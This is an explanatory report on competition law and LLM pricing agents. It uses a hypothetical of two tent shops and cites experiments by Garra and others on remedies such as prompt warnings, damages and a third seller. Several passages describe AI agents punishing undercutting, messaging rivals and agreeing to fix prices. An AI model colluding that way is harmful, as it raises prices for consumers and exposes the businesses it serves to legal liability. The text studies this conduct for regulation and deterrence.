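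Article 101 of the EU's main competition rules also forbids agreements, but adds "concerted practices". These are contacts that fall short of an agreement but replace some of the uncertainty of competition with cooperation. The UK's Chapter I prohibition covers both.

Competition law may apply even when firms have had little contact, as a case about Eturas, an online travel booking system, shows. As Ezrachi and Stucke describe it, the system's director e-mailed travel agencies to encourage smaller discounts, and the software then reduced any discount above 3 percent to 3 percent. In 2016 the EU's highest court held that a national court could presume that an agency took part in collusion if it knew of the message and did nothing to distance itself from it. Evidence that Eturas had sent the message was not enough to prove that an agency knew of it.

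### Two shops that only watch

Suppose two online shops, Alder and Birch, sell similar tents that cost them $40 each. Both let a language model set the price and tell it to maximize profit. This is the kiosk market with every price multiplied by 40, so competition would bring the tents to about $59, and a single owner of both shops would charge $77. For the first few months, the agents only read each other's public prices. Each agent matches any cut the other makes, so both settle at $77.

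Neither shop has broken Section 1, Article 101 or Chapter I. That would still be true if a forced price cut showed that both agents punish undercutting, as GPT-5.2 did in Tran and Yu's test.

Judges have allowed this pricing because it is hard to prohibit, not because they like the result. Harrington quotes Stephen Breyer, who called such pricing undesirable but could not see how to order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. A court could order Alder to charge $59, but it would then be regulating the price of tents and would have to revise its order whenever the price of nylon changed.

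Collusion is also hard to prove, because competing shops would raise their prices together too if nylon became more expensive. Harrington adds that a rule is a poor deterrent when firms can't predict which conduct would get them convicted.

Authorities have two ways around the agreement requirement. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can open a market investigation and try to remedy coordination without establishing whether the businesses reached an understanding. In the US, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair methods of competition", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce this ban without proving an agreement.

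The American route is narrow because an appeals court, in the 1984 case *Ethyl*, required at least a tacit agreement or some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of any legitimate business reason. Alder has an obvious business reason for installing software that maximizes profit, so the FTC would need something like an e-mail from Alder's manager explaining that matching every cut would teach Birch to stop discounting.

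The FTC says it has evidence of this kind against Amazon. It alleges that an Amazon program called Project Nessie identified products on which other shops would follow a price rise, that the program earned more than $1 billion in extra profit, and that Amazon paused it when it expected outside scrutiny. Sethi's *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* reports that the court declined to dismiss the claim in September 2024. But the court treated Nessie as the conduct of a single firm, which the FTC Act covers only if the FTC also shows anticompetitive intent.

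### The agents start to write

In the spring, the marketplace where both shops sell starts letting agents message each other. Alder's agent writes that it plans to keep its tent at $77 next month and hopes Birch will do the same. Birch's agent doesn't reply, and its price stays at $77.

Under US law, a claimant would have to show that Birch accepted the proposal. The message would help as a plus factor, and Harrington says that an expression of intent can be enough if it leads the firms to rely on each other. But Birch was already charging $77 before the message arrived, so its price alone doesn't show that it accepted.

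EU and UK law is stricter. The CMA tells firms not to share information such as next month's price with competitors. A human manager might have deleted the message unread, but an agent's software puts it straight into the prompt, and most of the small models that Tran and Yu trained copied a price that appeared in their prompts. Birch would therefore struggle to argue that the message could not have affected its price. Under the reasoning in *Eturas*, it also matters whether Birch itself knew of the message, and none of the decisions discussed here settles that question.

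Now suppose Birch's agent answers, "Agreed, $77 until August." If the law attributes these words to the shops, this is ordinary price-fixing. US courts treat price-fixing as illegal per se, which means they don't examine its effect on the market, so the shops could be liable even if the agents then failed to raise prices. In the experiments by Neves and Bussmann, the agents that talked earned less than the silent ones. Real firms using the agents that talked would have faced more legal risk than firms whose silent agents charged more.

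### Who answers for the agent

Liability falls on companies and people, since nobody can fine or imprison a language model. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, explained the department's thinking in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. In his view, intent lies in the human decision to contribute to a system and rely on it. The relevant questions are what people knew, what they did with that knowledge, and whether they knowingly used the system to do what they could not lawfully do themselves.

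Alder's manager could be in very different positions under this test:

| What the manager did | Likely position under Glad's test |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to make a deal with Birch | Used the agent to fix prices |
| Found the deal in the message log and left the agent running | Knew of the deal and relied on it |
| Never looked at the log and had no reason to expect a deal | Unclear, because the manager did not knowingly agree to anything |

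Glad stressed that the Sherman Act is a general intent crime. The government must prove that the conduct was intentional, but not that the defendant knew it was criminal, and a lawyer's approval is no defense. This would help a prosecutor against the manager who found the deal and kept quiet. It would help less against the manager who never looked, because the prosecutor would still have to identify some intentional conduct. Glad also said he was not announcing a theory for bringing charges.

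The first two managers therefore cannot defend themselves by saying "the model did it", which Glad says "is not compliance". But a test based on what managers know gives them a reason not to read the logs, and in the third case ignorance may protect the manager from a criminal charge.

The CMA's advice makes ignorance a weaker defence. It warns that a firm may break the law if it can reasonably expect a shared pricing tool to use a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told it so directly. If courts applied the same standard to agents' messages, the third manager would have to show that the deal could not reasonably have been expected. That is becoming harder, because Andon Labs has published several simulations in which agents with e-mail and a profit goal formed cartels. A shop that gives its agent both can expect to be asked whether it foresaw the same result.

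The CMA also says that a pricing consultant could be liable for using rivals' confidential information to recommend prices to them, or for helping them exchange that information. The company that trained Alder's model did neither if it only sold general access to the model. In the UK, the shops could face fines of up to 10 percent of annual turnover, and individuals can face fines, disqualification as directors or a criminal conviction.

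Collusion between pricing agents may be easier to detect than collusion between executives if the agents communicate in writing. Glad notes that every query to a pricing model leaves a log, and that engineers, data scientists and account managers may all know how a tool works. Any of them could report it. His department paid its first whistleblower reward, $1 million, in January 2026, and the CMA offers rewards of up to £250,000.

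A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered algorithmic pricing tools* (2026), a law firm's note on the speech, says that the department's position creates uncertainty for firms that use AI tools. This is true of shared pricing software, because courts disagree about when common use amounts to an agreement between competitors. For Alder and Birch, the law is unclear mainly about a deal nobody noticed, and is fairly clear about the silent months and about a deal the managers knew of.

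### Banning the rule instead of the agreement

Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, argues that Article 101 has a gap where self-learning software coordinates prices without human input. Ezrachi and Stucke make a similar case, mainly about US law. They argue that fast software can make tacit collusion possible in markets with too many sellers for people to manage it. The main current defense is to block mergers that make collusion easier, but they expect agencies and courts to underestimate that risk. They conclude that legislators must update antitrust law.

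Harrington proposes banning pricing rules that have collusive properties. Courts punish communication partly because they can't observe why a manager raised a price. But they could, at least in principle, inspect a program's pricing rule, so the law could forbid the rule itself, whether or not the firms communicated.

Harrington's example shows how hard it would be to write the ban. Two firms earn 4 each if both charge a high price and 2 each if both charge a low one. If their prices differ, the firm with the lower price earns 6 and the other earns 1. Both firms use a rule that sets the high price if their prices matched in the previous period and the low price if they differed.

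With these numbers, this apparent punishment rule doesn't quite deter cheating. A firm that cheats gains 2 today and loses 2 tomorrow, so cheating is profitable if the firm values tomorrow's profit even slightly less than today's. In the kiosk market, a one-period punishment is enough to deter any firm that values tomorrow's dollar at more than about 65 cents. The same rule can therefore keep prices high in one market but not in another. Anyone drafting a ban would have to specify whether it covers the retaliation or its effect.

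With a language model, there may also be no written rule to inspect. An agent's notes are a poor substitute. In Tran and Yu's tests, they did not reliably show whether the agent would punish a price cut, so an inspector who read only the notes could accuse the wrong firm.

### Auditing the prices

An audit avoids this problem by examining prices instead of the rule. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes one, which Garra cites as a complement to fines. The regulator uses a statistical test on a seller's pricing data to check whether the seller could have earned more by charging different prices, given the market it faced. A seller that was competing well should have had little to gain from changing its prices.

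In the kiosk market, such an audit would be easy to interpret if the regulator knew that a bottle costs the kiosk $1. If both kiosks charge $1.92, each earns $337 from a thousand swimmers but could have earned $412 by changing its own price, so it fails the audit. If both charge $1.47, neither could have earned more that way, so both pass. The audit would also detect prices that are high through habit or error, which a ban on punishment rules would not address.

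The audit is so broad that an incompetent shop that had never colluded could fail it because other prices would have earned more. The regulator does not have to know a seller's exact costs, because the audit checks whether the prices make sense for some plausible cost. But a seller could then pass by pretending to have higher costs. A kiosk that charged $1.92, as its rival did, would pass if the regulator accepted that a bottle cost it $1.53, so the regulator needs to know at least what range of costs is plausible. A seller that never varied its price would also have no data on what other prices would have earned, so it might have to experiment on customers to prove its innocence.

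### Would a ban punish good pricing?

The main objection to any such law is that it would deter firms from responding intelligently to the market. Every sensible seller looks at its rivals' prices, and even one that cares only about today's profit partly matches a rival's price cut. A law that treated this as collusion would punish ordinary competition.

Sethi replies that the objection applies to people but not to algorithms. Courts can examine and test an algorithm, which solves the problem of proof. A remedy is also available, because courts can order a firm to remove the feature that supports collusion without setting the firm's prices or hiding prices from the public. Sethi also argues that no new law is necessary, because courts could treat the use of an avoidable, collusive algorithm as a tacit agreement under the Sherman Act.

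For software with fixed rules, Sethi proposes that experts look for rules that make one firm's price depend on another's. Taken literally, this test would catch every repricing program that undercuts the cheapest offer, so the experts would need to look specifically for rules that punish discounts. For software that learns, Sethi proposes that the court run it in a simulated market and see whether it ends up systematically rewarding and punishing its rival.

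Language models cause the most trouble for this second test. Sethi relies on algorithms following predictable computational rules, but GPT-5.2's sessions in the same market ended very differently, and in other experiments a different prompt or a shorter price record changed the result. A firm and a regulator could each choose a reasonable simulation and get opposite verdicts. A court could reduce this problem by requiring the firm's actual prompt and data, many repeated runs, and a comparison with how an ordinary competitor would respond, but it would still have to decide how many bad runs make a tool unlawful.

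### A replication with DeepSeek

Before testing three remedies on language-model agents, Garra repeated the original experiment by Fish and colleagues, using DeepSeek-V3.1 because GPT-4 was too expensive. With 21 runs per prompt, 76 percent of the P1 runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29 percent of the P2 runs. About 5 percent of the P1 runs ended above the monopoly price, and none of the P2 runs did. The difference between the prompts is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00006).

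One DeepSeek result fits the original explanation badly. If high prices depend on agents following each other's cuts, the agents that charge more should follow more closely, as they did with GPT-4. With DeepSeek, the agents that charged less, those under P2, followed more closely. The coefficient on the rival's last price was 0.077 under P1 and 0.165 under P2. Garra warns that prices had mostly settled by the time these coefficients were measured, but the pattern was the same in the first 150 periods, when they were 0.329 under P1 and 0.526 under P2.

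### A warning, a penalty and a third seller

Garra then ran each remedy seven times with each prompt, using a single currency scale, and compared the results with the seven untreated runs at that scale.

| Remedy | Average price, P1 | Average price, P2 | Price index, P1 | Price index, P2 | Runs above the competitive price, P1 and P2 (of 7 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 and 2 |
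| Warning in the prompt | $1.58 | $1.45 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 and 4 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | $1.43 | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 and 2 |
| Third seller | $1.33 | $1.29 | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 and 0 |

The warning told agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might intervene or impose penalties if prices stayed too high. P1 agents charged less with the warning, but six of their seven runs still ended above the competitive price. P2 agents charged slightly more with it, perhaps by chance or perhaps because the mention of high prices led them to raise theirs. The CMA suggests that firms stress-test the prompts of language-model pricing tools and add explicit constraints against collusion. Based on Garra's result, a sentence in the prompt appears to help but is a weak safeguard.

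The damages remedy took money away instead. From period 25, the program calculated a chance of detection from the average price index over the last 25 periods:

chance of detection = 0.02 + 0.8 × (average index − 0.2) + 0.5 × latest rise in the index

Negative terms count as zero, and the total can't exceed 1. The program also kept a running balance for each firm based on its overcharge, which is the amount by which its price exceeds the competitive price, multiplied by its sales. Each period, the program carried over 90 percent of the old balance and added 15 percent of the new overcharge. The penalty was the chance of detection times the balance. Agents did not know the formula and saw only their profit after the penalty.

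Garra based this on Harrington's 2005 theory of cartels, in which a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. A fixed fine is the same whether the cartel charges $1.60 or $1.92, so it gives the cartel no reason to choose the lower price.

If both firms held the monopoly price, the account would grow to about 24.7 and the chance of detection to 66 percent. The penalty of 16.3 would reduce each firm's profit from 33.75 to about 17.4, less than the 22.3 it would earn by competing. But a cartel that knew the formula could charge about $1.65 and keep about 26.9 after the penalty, so collusion would still be more profitable than competing. The P1 agents charged only $1.51. They probably responded to falling profits without working out how much a cartel could profitably charge, and a more capable model might earn more.

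The third seller, which was not a language model, picked a random price between about $1.43 and $1.52 each period regardless of what the others did, so the two agents could neither threaten it nor win its cooperation. Adding it lowered the competitive price for the two agents from $1.47 to about $1.39, and the index in the table uses the lower figure. Both pairs of agents still ended up charging less than that. Garra notes that a regulator should not necessarily want prices this low, and that somebody would have to run the third firm.

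The results come from one model and seven runs per condition, and Garra calls them exploratory. The gap between the prompts was statistically significant without a remedy (p = 0.01) but not with the warning (p = 0.25) or the damages (p = 0.48). With so few runs, a gap can remain without being statistically significant. The gap also narrowed partly because P2 prices rose.

The damages remedy also relies on information and powers that real regulators lack. The program had the exact competitive price, while an authority would have to estimate it from costs and demand. The program also collected the penalty every period, while real damages come years later, if at all. Under present law, a court could not award damages against the silent Alder and Birch, because they did nothing illegal.

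### Marketplaces that reward price cuts

A marketplace can change how it displays products without proving an agreement among sellers. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest studied rules that make sellers that cut their prices more visible to customers.

Suppose the marketplace shows each visitor only the cheaper tent, and picks one at random if the prices are equal. With a hundred visitors a day, Alder and Birch can together earn at most about $2,200 a day, or $1,100 each, by both charging $72. If Alder cuts its price by a dollar, it gets nearly the whole $2,200, nearly doubling its profit. When visitors could see both tents, undercutting Birch raised Alder's profit by only 22 percent.

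This still isn't enough to stop patient sellers from colluding. If Birch would respond to cheating by selling at cost forever, Alder would resist cheating as long as it valued tomorrow's dollar at 50 cents or more. With the usual discount factor of 0.95, cheating would become worthwhile even against that threat if the marketplace also promised that, for 14 days, it would show only the seller that cut its price, whatever its rival did next. But the price would fall well below $72 only if the shops then competed for the next turn, and visitors would see just one tent in the meantime.

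Johnson and colleagues found something similar. In their theory, rewarding price cuts can help buyers even when sellers are extremely patient and want to collude. In their simulations, buyers sometimes gained only when the rules took account of sellers' past behavior and treated some sellers differently from others. The simulated sellers were Q-learning programs, so the results may not hold for language models, which can read a marketplace's rules and plan around them. Sellers on Amazon already compete for a featured offer that depends heavily on price, and repricing companies responded with the resetting strategies that Musolff describes.
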